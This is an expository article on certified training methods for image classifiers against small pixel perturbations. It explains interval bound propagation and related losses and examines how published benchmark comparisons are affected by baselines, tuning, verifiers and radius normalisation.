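# Benchmarking and Fair Comparison of Certified Training Methods

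## What a certified training result measures

Certified training is a way of training neural networks, mostly image classifiers, so that a computer program can later prove that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. Researchers rank the methods by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. Papers usually introduce a new method with a table showing that it has higher certified accuracy than its predecessors. Certified accuracy depends on the method, but also on the length of training, how carefully it was tuned, the choice of network, the size of the changes allowed and the program that attempts the proofs. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much of a reported gain comes from the method.

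### Perturbations and threat models

A classifier can label one image correctly and mislabel another that looks identical to a person. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) named such mislabeled images "adversarial examples" and reported that a well-chosen change too small to see could arbitrarily alter a network's prediction. In the standard illustration, also used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda until someone adds a faint pattern to it. The added pattern, which is the difference between the two images, is called the adversarial perturbation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) found that networks often give these wrong answers with high confidence.

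Whether a network withstands such changes depends on which changes count, and a threat model is a precise statement of that. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who speak of an "attack model", attach to every input a set of allowed perturbations. In certified training the set is nearly always an $\ell_\infty$ ball: every pixel value may change, each independently of the others, by at most a fixed amount $\epsilon$, the perturbation radius. Written out, the ball around an image $x$ is

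$$B(x,\epsilon) = \{x' : |x'_j - x_j| \le \epsilon \text{ for every pixel value } j\}.$$

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Rotating the picture by a couple of degrees typically changes many pixel values by far more than that, so no certificate of this kind covers the rotation, even though few viewers would notice it.

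A classifier computes a score $f_i$ for each class $i$ and predicts the class with the highest score. For the correct class $c$ and another class $i$, the margin is $m_i(x') = f_c(x') - f_i(x')$. The network is robust at $x$ if every margin is positive at every point of the ball.

### The three accuracies

Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which a given attack program searches the ball and finds no misclassified point. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which a verification program, or verifier, proves that the answer cannot change within the radius.

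The quantity that people would like to know is a fourth one: true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs at which the network is right on the whole ball. Nobody can compute it exactly for networks of useful size, but the other measures bracket it. A valid proof covers every point in the ball, so every certified input is truly robust, and certified accuracy cannot exceed the true figure. A successful attack produces an actual misclassified point, so every input it breaks is truly vulnerable. A failed attack settles nothing, since a better one might have succeeded, and adversarial accuracy therefore cannot fall below the true figure. Since the unperturbed image also lies in the ball, the whole ordering is

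$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{true robust} \;\le\; \text{adversarial} \;\le\; \text{natural}.$$

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), which re-runs the main methods in common code, reports all three measurable accuracies (natural, adversarial and certified) for each network. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, at radius 2/255, its network trained with a method called MTL-IBP has a natural accuracy of 78.82%, an adversarial accuracy of 67.69% and a certified accuracy of 64.41%. The network's true robust accuracy lies between the last two figures, which are 3.28 points apart. Another network in the same table, trained only against attacks, has 88.67% natural and 72.41% adversarial accuracy. Its certified accuracy is about zero because the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Since this reflects only the verifier's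 failure to find a proof, the network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere up to 72.41%, and it may well be the more robust of the two.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how far to trust the upper end. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point in the ball, repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the network's loss, and clips the result back into the ball. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of five example images per dataset and found that the final loss values were tightly clustered, so they conjectured that no attack using gradients would do much better. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed a case where PGD is not enough. They ran it on a handwritten "eight" and a small network, with 200 steps from each of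 ten starting points at radius 0.1. The network still classified the worst image PGD found as an "eight", but exhaustive search found one it classified as a "two". The two findings are compatible if PGD is nearly optimal on most images, but a guarantee has to hold for the rest as well.

### Complete and incomplete verification

Verifying an input means finding the smallest margin in the ball and checking its sign. Solving this problem exactly is NP-hard, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. An incomplete verifier instead computes a lower bound on the smallest margin. If the bound is positive, the input is verified. A negative bound leaves the case open, because the network may be vulnerable there or the bound may be too loose.

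A complete verifier continues from that point. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual scheme, branch and bound. Most of these networks use the ReLU function, $\text{ReLU}(t) = \max(0,t)$, whose graph consists of two straight pieces. The verifier picks a ReLU whose input could fall on either piece, splits the problem into one case per piece, and runs an incomplete verifier on each case, which gives less pessimistic bounds. It repeats this until every case has a positive bound or an attack produces a counterexample. With unlimited time it would settle every input. In practice researchers set a timeout, and *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) points out that a complete verifier with a timeout is in effect an incomplete one.

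Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, tried a looser method on the images it left unresolved, and counted any still unresolved as attackable. For one small network on the MNIST handwritten digits at radius 0.3, 58 of the 10,000 test images timed out, which could understate certified accuracy by up to 0.58 points. Unresolved images always count against the network, so the reported figure is still a valid lower bound. But it also depends partly on the verifier, and a different verifier can change the same network's score by several points.

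### Interval bound propagation by hand

The cheapest verifier, and the one on which nearly all the methods below rest, is interval bound propagation (IBP). It replaces each number in the network by an interval that must contain it and pushes the intervals through, layer by layer. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues illustrate it on a toy network with two inputs,

$$y = 2 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad x_1, x_2 \in [-1, 1].$$

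1. The sum of two numbers from $[-1,1]$ lies in $[-2,2]$.
2. ReLU turns negative values into zero and leaves the rest alone, so its output lies in $[0,2]$.
3. Two minus a number from $[0,2]$ lies in $[0,2]$.

So three lines of arithmetic prove that $y$ is between 0 and 2 for all infinitely many allowed inputs. The interval is exact here, because the input $(1,1)$ gives 0 and $(-1,-1)$ gives 2.

For a general layer with weight matrix $W$ and offset $b$, it is easier to track the centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$ of each interval. The new centre is $W\mu + b$ and the new half-width is $|W|r$, where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. In the toy network the centre is 0 and both half-widths are 1, so the sum has half-width 2, as above. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

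Interval bounds are loose because interval arithmetic does not track which quantities depend on the same input. If two neurons both compute $x_1 + x_2$ and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but the intervals give $[-4,4]$. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a small two-class network that is robust because the wrong class's score minus the right one's never exceeds $-0.3$. IBP cannot prove this, because its upper bound on the difference is 0.6. These errors compound with depth. Müller and colleagues measured how much the intervals widen in each layer and found factors between 10 and 100 for most linear and convolutional layers. IBP therefore cannot usefully bound ordinarily trained deep networks, which is why networks are given special training.

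### The objective and the losses that stand in for it

Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make a loss small on the training images. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the loss on one image is a function of the margins,

$$\ell(m) = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne c} e^{-m_i}\Big),$$

which shrinks as the margins grow. Robust training asks for more. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, the aim is

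$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} \ell(m(x'))\Big],$$

where the expectation runs over the training data. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss, and computing it is as hard as exact verification. Every method replaces it with something cheaper.

Adversarial training runs an attack and uses the loss at the point it returns, $\ell(m(x_{\text{adv}}))$, which can only underestimate the worst-case loss. The resulting networks hold up well against attacks but are hard to certify, as the CTBench zero shows. Using a verifier's lower bound on the margins, $\underline{m}$, gives a loss that can only overestimate the worst case, because $\ell$ rises when margins fall.

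IBP as a training method uses $\ell(\underline{m}_{\text{IBP}}(x,\epsilon))$, which is a true upper bound on the worst-case loss. In Müller and colleagues' small example the true worst-case loss is about 0.55 and the IBP loss about 1.04, so training pushes against a danger nearly twice its real size. Gowal and colleagues found that this needs a gentle start. They raise the radius slowly from zero to the training radius, which may be larger than the one used in testing, and they minimise a mixture,

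$$\kappa\,\ell(m(x)) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\underline{m}_{\text{IBP}}(x,\epsilon)),$$

with $\kappa$ falling from 1 to 1/2. The second term is an upper bound on the worst case. The mixture need not be, since its first term is only the loss on the unperturbed image.

CROWN-IBP, from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, tightens the bound. It uses intervals for the inner layers and then, for the final margins, a technique called CROWN that encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and so keeps track of how the output depends on the input. Its loss is

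$$\kappa\,\ell(m(x)) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell\big((1-\beta)\,\underline{m}_{\text{IBP}} + \beta\,\underline{m}_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}\big),$$

and the authors let $\beta$ decline during training. A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is itself a valid lower bound, so the robust term is still a true upper bound on the worst-case loss. Later work derived a cheaper version that bounds the loss directly instead of one margin per class, and this is the version that CTBench runs under the same name.

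The remaining methods give up the guarantee during training. SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, runs an attack, shifts the resulting point inwards if necessary, and applies IBP to a small box around the shifted point $x'$:

$$\ell(\underline{m}_{\text{IBP}}(x', \lambda\epsilon)), \qquad 0 < \lambda \le 1.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, SABR is IBP, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero it becomes adversarial training. Its loss is not a true upper bound on the worst-case loss, because the small box leaves out most of the ball. In the toy network, let $y$ be the margin between two classes, so that the worst input is $(1,1)$, with margin 0 and loss 0.69. An attack that starts at $(-0.5,-0.5)$ never moves, because the ReLU is flat there and the gradient is zero. SABR with $\lambda = 0.2$ then considers only inputs between $-0.7$ and $-0.3$, where the margin is always 2, and gives a loss of 0.13 instead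 of 0.69. Half of all random starting points fail in this way, which is why attacks usually restart several times. For real networks, *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) describes SABR's approximation as unsound but generally more precise than IBP's, and reports that the tightness of the interval bounds depends more on the size of the small box than on $\epsilon$.

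TAPS (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) splits the network in two instead. It uses IBP to propagate the full ball through the first layers, which gives a box of possible intermediate values. For each rival class, it then runs a separate attack on the remaining layers to find the smallest margin within that box, and those margins go into $\ell$. Ordinary differentiation gives no usable gradient from the attacked point back to the edges of the box, so TAPS uses an artificial one to train both parts together. The over-estimate from the first part and the under-estimate from the second partly cancel, and the result can be above or below the true worst-case loss. TAPS minimises the product $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAPS}} \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}$, which is not an upper bound either. In the toy network with a perfect attack, both factors equal the true 0.69, but their product is 0.48. STAPS does the same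 with SABR's small box in place of the full ball, so it also lacks the guarantee.

MTL-IBP, due to De Palma and colleagues, is the simplest of the group, a weighted sum of the attack loss and the IBP loss:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell(m(x_{\text{adv}})) + \alpha\,\ell(\underline{m}_{\text{IBP}}(x,\epsilon)).$$

At $\alpha = 1$ it is an upper bound, at $\alpha = 0$ a lower one, and in between it can be either.

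The choice of training loss does not affect the validity of the certificates, because a verifier checks the finished network using sound bounds. Training with a loss that is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss only removes the assurance that a small training loss means a robust network.

### The trade-off between natural and certified accuracy

Each of these methods has a setting that controls how strongly training favours provability, and changing it trades natural accuracy against certified accuracy. In CTBench, the standard seven-layer network reaches 91.27% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training, but only 48.51% after IBP training for radius 8/255, with a certified accuracy of 35.28%.

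The 2023 TAPS paper shows the effect of changing the gradient weight on MNIST at radius 0.3. The weight, listed in the first column, sets how much the TAPS part of the gradient counts relative to the IBP part.

| Training loss | Natural (%) | Adversarial (%) | Certified (%) | Average time per image (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 97.6 | 93.37 | 93.15 | 2.3 |
| Weight 1 | 97.86 | 93.80 | 93.36 | 4.5 |
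| Weight 5 | 97.94 | 94.01 | 93.62 | 6.9 |
| Weight 10 | 98.25 | 94.43 | 93.02 | 15.7 |
| Weight 15 (part of test set) | 98.53 | 95.00 | 91.55 | 42.8 |
| Weight 20 (part of test set) | 98.75 | 94.33 | 82.67 | 73.7 |
| TAPS alone (part of test set) | 98.5 | 94.50 | 17.50 | 817.1 |

Natural accuracy rises with the weight. Certified accuracy rises briefly, then falls, slowly at first and then steeply, while adversarial accuracy barely changes. In the last row, the network withstands the attack on 94.5% of images, but the verifier can certify only 17.5%. Which row to publish is a judgement, because weight 5 has the best certified accuracy, while weight 10 is 0.6 points lower on that measure but 0.31 points higher on natural accuracy.

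Researchers disagree about how to set the dial. Mao, Müller and colleagues hold that the central problem is approximating the worst-case loss precisely in a form that is still easy to optimise. On a small network, where they could compute the exact value, TAPS came closest. De Palma and colleagues tested the idea on the standard seven-layer network, using 100 validation images and a time-limited estimate of the worst case. The models with the best combined loss overestimated the worst case at radius 2/255 and underestimated it at 8/255, so the closest approximation was not the best choice. That sample is small, but the last row of the table supports the same conclusion: TAPS without its IBP factor is the closer approximation, yet it produces a network that the verifier can hardly certify. For MTL-IBP the best values of $\alpha$ were about 0.5 at the larger radius and between 0.001 and 0.01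 at the smaller one, so using one radius's value at the other would make the method look poor.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) concludes that a method can achieve a curve of pairs of natural and certified accuracy, and that a published result is one point on that curve, chosen by the researchers who published it.

### What stands behind one published number

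De Palma and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 63.24% for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. That figure depends on the loss and on the following choices.

- The dataset, here CIFAR-10, one of a handful on which nearly all papers report.
- The evaluation radius of 2/255 and the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The radius used in training is a separate choice, and for this setting MTL-IBP runs its attack over a larger ball than the one it is tested on.
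- A network of seven layers with batch normalisation, a rescaling step, after every layer. Some of the figures beside it in the same table come from networks twice as wide.
- The schedule: how many epochs of ordinary training come first, how many the radius takes to grow, how long training continues at full radius, and when the learning rate drops.
- The hyperparameters, which include $\alpha$, the learning rate, the strength of two kinds of regularisation, and the number and size of attack steps (eight steps here, against one in the paper's other settings). De Palma and colleagues tuned directly on the evaluation images, which they call seemingly standard practice, and Kaulen and colleagues note that most publications disclose neither the aim of their tuning nor its procedure.
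- The random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the images. De Palma and colleagues repeated the experiment three more times for a single benchmark.
- The verifier, in this case a branch-and-bound program called OVAL. CTBench uses a different one, MN-BaB.
- The timeout, after which an undecided image counts as a failure: 1,000 seconds per image in CTBench, ten minutes for the exact solver in the 2018 IBP paper.

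## Published comparison tables and how they are assembled

Researchers who introduce a new method train and verify their own network, but they often copy the other figures in their comparison table from older papers with different choices for nearly every item in the list above.

### The five usual settings

The same five settings recur in these tables, and CTBench uses them too: MNIST at radii 0.1 and 0.3, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255, and TinyImageNet, a set of 64×64 photographs in 200 classes, at 1/255. The radii are for pixel values between 0 and 1.

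Four of the five settings go back at least to 2018. Gowal and colleagues tested IBP on MNIST at four radii from 0.1 to 0.4, on CIFAR-10 at the two radii still in use, on SVHN (photographed house numbers) at 0.01, and on a downscaled ImageNet at 1/255. A year later, Zhang and colleagues kept the MNIST and CIFAR-10 settings and added CIFAR-10 at 16/255. Some radii may have dropped out because there were few earlier results to compare new methods with. Gowal and colleagues listed only one earlier certified result for MNIST at 0.2 and none at 0.4, and Zhang and colleagues found none for CIFAR-10 at 16/255. However, SVHN also dropped out, despite having two earlier results.

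TinyImageNet became practical later because it has 200 classes. The original CROWN-IBP computes a separate bound for each class and cannot scale to it, as Mao and colleagues note in CTBench. The published CROWN-IBP score on TinyImageNet comes from a 2020 variant that needs less computation. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reported TinyImageNet at 1/255 as one of its two headline results.

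ImageNet has remained marginal in these comparisons, and the largest dataset in CTBench is TinyImageNet. Gowal and colleagues shrank ImageNet's images to 64×64 pixels, kept all 1,000 classes and trained a network with 8 million parameters. It reached 15.96% natural and 6.13% certified accuracy, while ordinary training gave 51.16% natural accuracy. They verified the network using only interval bounds because an exact solver was too slow at that size, so a stronger verifier might have certified more. The certified accuracy is well above the 0.1% that a constant prediction would score, but scores this low make it hard to tell methods apart.

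### The progress on paper

For every method it re-runs, CTBench also lists the scores previously published for it. These are the certified accuracies, in percent:

| Method | MNIST 0.1 | MNIST 0.3 | CIFAR-10 2/255 | CIFAR-10 8/255 | TinyImageNet 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (2021 version) | 97.95 | 93.10 | 52.85 | 34.97 | 17.87 |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.76 | 92.98 | 53.97 | 33.38 | 17.93 |
| SABR | 98.22 | 93.40 | 62.84 | 35.13 | 20.46 |
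| TAPS | 98.39 | 93.62 | 61.56 | 35.10 | 20.82 |
| STAPS | 98.37 | 93.51 | 62.98 | 34.65 | 22.16 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.38 | 93.62 | 63.24 | 35.44 | 26.09 |

From IBP to MTL-IBP, certified accuracy rises by 10.39 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and by 8.22 on TinyImageNet, but by only about half a point in the other three settings. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gain is 0.47 points, or 47 of the 10,000 test images. MNIST at 0.1 has almost no room for improvement, since an ordinarily trained network classifies only 99.50% of the unperturbed digits correctly.

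The gains from method to method are uneven. SABR accounts for 9.99 of the 10.39 points gained at 2/255, and MTL-IBP adds the remaining 0.40. TAPS scores lower than SABR at 2/255, and STAPS scores lower than plain IBP at 8/255.

At 8/255, published natural accuracy rises 4.41 points, from 48.94% for IBP to 53.35% for MTL-IBP, while certified accuracy stays roughly the same, so most of the claimed improvement in that setting is in natural accuracy. At 2/255, natural accuracy rises by more than 13 points, from 66.84% to 80.11%.

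Most of the gain in certified accuracy at 8/255 seems to have come early. The older papers report verified error, so the certified accuracies here are 100 minus that figure. Gowal and colleagues reported 32.04%, compared with 21.78% for a method by Eric Wong and co-workers, which bounds each ReLU much as CROWN does and takes far more computation to train. That is a gain of 10.26 points in one paper, compared with 3.40 over the following five years. The size of the early gain depends on the baseline, though. The same table lists 26.67% for another method, measured at a radius of 0.03 (7.65/255). That radius is slightly smaller, and so slightly easier, but using this baseline would cut the gain by about half.

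At 2/255, early results changed little. Wong's method reached 53.89% in 2018, IBP 50.02% the same year, CROWN-IBP 53.97% in 2019, and the improved IBP 52.85% in 2021. SABR then reached 62.84%.

### Where the baseline rows come from

Gowal and colleagues used two kinds of baseline in one table. They trained ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks and Wong's method in their own code, on architectures they also used for IBP, and verified the results with an exact solver. They also added figures from other papers under the heading "Reported in literature". They warn in footnotes that these figures may come from different networks and attack settings, that all but one group used inexact verifiers, and that the remaining group tested only 1,000 images for one of its MNIST entries.

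The table includes both quoted and re-run scores for Wong's method, which gives some idea of how much the two can differ. On MNIST at 0.3, the quoted score is 56.90% and the re-run score is 73.08%. The two networks have similar natural accuracy (85.13% and 86.48%), so the exact solver probably explains much of the 16-point difference. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the quoted score is higher, at 53.89% against 50.04% for the re-run. IBP scored 50.02%, so it would have roughly tied with Wong's method if Gowal and colleagues had shown only their re-run. Because they also included the quoted score, they had to concede that Wong's method did better in this setting.

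Zhang and colleagues also printed both kinds, and their footnotes show how much the choice of baseline matters. Their best CROWN-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has a certified accuracy of 33.06%. They had several IBP figures to set beside it:

| IBP baseline, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Certified (%) | Lead of CROWN-IBP (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, exact solver | 32.04 | 1.02 |
| Same result, interval bounds only | 31.56 | 1.50 |
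| Trained without an extra attack loss, interval bounds only | 26.48 | 6.58 |
| Best re-run by Zhang and colleagues | 29.19 | 3.87 |

The third row exists because Zhang and colleagues wrote to the IBP team and learned that the published score had needed an additional adversarial loss, which the IBP paper omits from its description of the training loss. They argue that 26.48% is the right comparison, and it is right in that neither method then has the extra loss. But their own re-run, with the same code and a schedule that lowered the learning rate later, did better, partly because they tried three ways of weighting the natural loss. The lead of 3.87 points is the fairest of the four because both methods used the same network, schedule and set of weightings.

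The CROWN-IBP paper's choice of verifiers is harder to judge. For "a fair comparison", it replaced Gowal and colleagues' exact-solver results with the lower ones from interval bounds, which reduced the IBP baseline's verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 50.02% to 44.12%. It reported 53.97% for its own network in that setting, using the tighter CROWN-IBP bound. That is a lead of 9.85 points, which would have been 3.95 against the exact-solver result. Giving each method its own fast verifier has some merit. In a separate test on a small network, IBP-trained weights verified worse under CROWN than under interval bounds, so CROWN would probably not have raised the baseline. However, the higher exact-solver result was already available in Gowal and colleagues' paper.

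Later comparisons reused these figures. For all five CROWN-IBP entries, CTBench's list of published scores cites the 2020 paper on the variant that needs less computation. Three of them, the two for MNIST and the one for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, match to the last digit the natural and certified accuracies that Zhang and colleagues had published for the original method, and were almost certainly copied over. These three also use different weightings of the loss: the weight on the natural loss falls from 1 to 0 for MNIST at 0.1, falls from 1 to 0.5 for MNIST at 0.3, and stays at zero for CIFAR-10. The "CROWN-IBP" row therefore combines two versions of the method and several configurations. The gap between its 53.97% and SABR's 62.84% includes the effects of a new loss, a complete verifier (MN-BaB) in place of a fast bound, and a network with batch normalisation after all but its last layer.

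A quoted baseline can also make a comparison stricter. To shorten training, Shi and colleagues drew the initial weights from a distribution that keeps the interval bounds from exploding, put batch normalisation after every layer, and added two regularisers during the ramp-up. They reached 34.97% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with 160 epochs in total, while the best earlier methods had trained for hundreds or thousands of epochs. Even CROWN-IBP, which needs less compute, had used 2,000. The quoted networks trained for longer, which puts the new method at a disadvantage and strengthens the claim that it shortens training. The comparison can't settle whether IBP is a better loss than CROWN-IBP, because the quoted CROWN-IBP networks had neither the new initialisation nor the regularisers.

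One of Müller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tables lists the source of each entry, and they state that they computed all the certified and adversarial accuracies in it with MN-BaB, so the entries don't differ in verifier. Entries taken from other papers still depend on how those papers trained their networks, although SABR's own hyperparameters mostly follow those of Shi and colleagues, which keeps them fairly close to the IBP baseline's.

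### Which result gets printed

Researchers train many networks and publish results for only a few, so the criterion they use to choose affects the ranking. Zhang and colleagues show this unusually clearly because they published results for all three of their weightings of the natural loss. For CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training without any natural loss gives 45.98% natural and 33.06% certified accuracy, while letting the natural weight end at one half gives 54.53% and 30.45%. A researcher selecting for certified accuracy would report the first result, and one selecting for the sum of the two accuracies would report the second, whose sum is almost six points higher.

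According to Kaulen and colleagues, CTBench tuned for certified accuracy alone, and De Palma and colleagues tuned for the sum of natural and certified accuracy. The papers Kaulen and colleagues criticize for not disclosing how they tuned include those on SABR, TAPS, CROWN-IBP and short warm-up. The criticism seems a little harsh for CROWN-IBP, since the paper gives three weightings and a paragraph of advice on choosing among them, but it never states a single tuning objective. Gowal and colleagues did state theirs. They tried two final weightings for each network and kept the better, and for the networks they trained themselves they report the training radius with the lowest verified error.

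Researchers can also choose among random seeds, for example by training one configuration with three seeds and publishing only the best result. The main comparison tables of Gowal and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and CTBench all print one number per configuration with no spread, so they don't show whether it comes from a single run, an average or the best of several runs. CTBench does report means and standard deviations from independent runs in an appendix. Zhang and colleagues instead compared the best, median and worst verified errors across 18 small and medium-sized architectures on MNIST and 17 on CIFAR-10, "to discourage hand-tuning on a small set of models". IBP's worst and median results were often far from its best, which a table of best results would have hidden.

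### Quoting or re-running

Mao and colleagues say researchers quote published results because rerunning the methods takes too much compute. Gowal and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 3,200 epochs on 32 TPU cores, and they could not run Wong's method on their largest network. Even on their smallest MNIST network, Wong's method took two minutes per epoch, against 3.5 seconds for IBP. Newer methods need less compute, and SABR trains on CIFAR-10 in about seven hours on one graphics card. But tuning requires many runs, and Kaulen and colleagues put CTBench's grid search at up to 250 evaluations. At seven hours each, these would occupy one card for about ten weeks, for one method in one setting, before verification.

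Quoting published results also protects an older method from being trained carelessly by a competitor. Gowal and colleagues ran adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and got an adversarial accuracy of 24.05%, well below IBP's 34.77%. Mądry and colleagues had published 47.04% for the same radius. Their attack was weaker, with 20 steps where Gowal and colleagues used 200 steps from each of ten starting points, but that difference is unlikely to account for 23 points. Gowal and colleagues say in a footnote that IBP's advantage holds only for the network sizes they tried. The people who invented a method usually know best how to train it, so their own number is a reasonable estimate of what it can do.

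That argument is strongest when the inventors tuned hard and the conditions match. Mao and colleagues think that neither is generally true. They note that verifiers and time budgets differ between the quoted and new results, and they accuse existing work of systematically under-tuning hyperparameters. Under-tuning could happen even in good faith because, according to Kaulen and colleagues, researchers mostly adjust parameters by hand until one configuration compares favourably with the state of the art. They have little reason to continue once the new method beats a quoted result. If they stop there, the new method's score is also lower than it could be, and the next paper quotes it as a baseline.

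## Perturbation radii, input normalisation and norms

Anyone who copies a score from another paper assumes that both papers defended against the same perturbations. Matching radii don't guarantee this, because researchers measure radii on several scales. For the same reason, two papers may report different radii for the same perturbations.

### One threat on several scales

An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most researchers divide by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. Many then standardise the result: for each colour channel they subtract the mean $\mu$ over the training images and divide by the standard deviation $s$. A perturbed pixel value $x+\delta$ becomes

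$$\frac{x+\delta-\mu}{s} = \frac{x-\mu}{s} + \frac{\delta}{s}.$$

Subtracting the mean during input normalisation does not change the perturbation, but dividing by the scale $s$ changes a pixel radius $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon/s$. The table gives the two usual CIFAR-10 radii on five scales.

| Scale of the inputs | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 2 | 8 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.0078 | 0.0314 |
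| −1 to 1 | 0.0157 | 0.0627 |
| Standardised, $s = 0.225$ | 0.0349 | 0.1394 |
| Standardised, $s = 0.25$ | 0.0314 | 0.1255 |

Normalising inputs by a standard deviation of 0.25 turns a radius of 2/255 into 8/255. Two papers could therefore both report a radius of 8/255 while one allows pixel changes four times as large as the other.

The likely mistake is to apply a paper's pixel radius to inputs that are already standardised. With $s = 0.225$, a nominal 8/255 then allows changes of only 1.8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and certified accuracy will look much too high. A nominal 2/255 allows only 0.45 of a step, so the certificate covers no 8-bit image other than the original.

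The standard deviation also differs between channels. If the three values were 0.20, 0.225 and 0.25, a pixel radius of 2/255 would become 0.0392, 0.0349 and 0.0314, so the threat could not be described by a single radius in standardised units. The simplest fix is to make standardisation the first layer of the network. This layer is linear with weights $1/s$, so interval propagation converts the radius for each channel, and the input radius stays in pixel units.

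### Confirmed cases

Gowal and colleagues standardised the channels of CIFAR-10 and SVHN but not MNIST. They state in a footnote that they measure $\epsilon$ on images scaled between 0 and 1. Without that footnote, it would be unclear whether the reported 8/255 was measured before or after standardisation.

Matthew Mirman and co-workers had published a related training method in the same year, but with a different image normalisation and hence different radii. Gowal and colleagues put those results in an appendix instead of their main table, and added that they had confirmed with Mirman's team that IBP did significantly better. Separating the results was sensible, since putting them in the same column would have implied that the methods were tested under the same threat model.

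No such problem with the radius is documented for the method of Kai Xiao and co-workers, which trains networks to be easier for an exact solver to verify. Gowal and colleagues list its scores at radii of 2/255 and 8/255, and none of their caveats about quoted results concerns its radius.

*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong et al., 2018), whose method was the main baseline for the 2018 IBP paper, also uses radii of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. It describes the optimiser, learning rate, batch size and growth of the radius for CIFAR-10, but not how the inputs are scaled. The denominator of 255 strongly suggests pixel units, but confirming this would require checking the code.

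A radius can be ambiguous even within one paper. Gowal and colleagues list their CIFAR-10 networks in a table as trained at 2/255 and 8/255, but their appendix gives a training radius 10% above the target, which would be 2.2/255 and 8.8/255. This doesn't affect the certified accuracies, because the evaluation radius is the same either way, but anyone reproducing the networks from the table alone would train them at a smaller radius.

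### Rounding

Gowal and colleagues list a baseline from Dvijotham and co-workers under 8/255, although its radius is 7.65/255. This looks like rounding, since 8/255 is 0.03137 and cutting it to 0.03 makes the radius 4.4% smaller. Published IBP scores fall by about three points for each 1/255 between the two CIFAR-10 radii, 2/255 and 8/255. At that rate, the 0.35/255 reduction would add roughly one point to the score. The decline is probably slower near 8/255 than near 2/255, but even at half the rate the rounding would add half a point, about as much as the whole published gain from IBP to MTL-IBP in this setting.

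Other rounded values do less harm. Writing 0.0314 for 8/255 changes the radius by about a tenth of a percent. Some conventional radii are not whole multiples of 1/255, such as 0.01 for SVHN (2.55/255) and 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST (25.5/255 and 76.5/255). These cause no confusion as long as everyone uses the same decimal.

### Clipping to valid pixel values

MNIST pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.3 around an image can include invalid values. For example, a black pixel can range over $[-0.3, 0.3]$. Clipping the perturbed input to valid values halves this range to $[0, 0.3]$. It also halves a white pixel's range, to $[0.7, 1]$, but a mid-grey pixel keeps its full range of $[0.2, 0.8]$.

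Clipping can have a large effect on interval bounds. In the first layer of Gowal and colleagues' small network, each neuron receives a patch of 4×4 pixels. If all 16 pixels are black and all the weights are 1, the sum lies in $[-4.8, 4.8]$ without clipping, so the ReLU that follows could be on either of its two pieces and the verifier has to allow for both. With clipping, the sum lies in $[0, 4.8]$, and the ReLU always passes it on unchanged. If half the weights were −1 instead, the unclipped interval would be the same, and clipping would reduce it to $[-2.4, 2.4]$.

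Clipping to the valid pixel range matters most on MNIST, where the radius is large and most of each image is black. At radius 0.3, it narrows the perturbation range for 154 of the 256 possible pixel values. On CIFAR-10, it does so for 16 values at radius 8/255 and four at 2/255.

Gowal and colleagues and Wong and colleagues both start their bound computation from the input box $x_0 - \epsilon$ to $x_0 + \epsilon$, without clipping. A certificate for the unclipped box also covers the clipped one, so this choice is safe and at worst understates robustness to real images. However, it puts a network at a disadvantage against one whose verifier clips, even if the two networks are identical.

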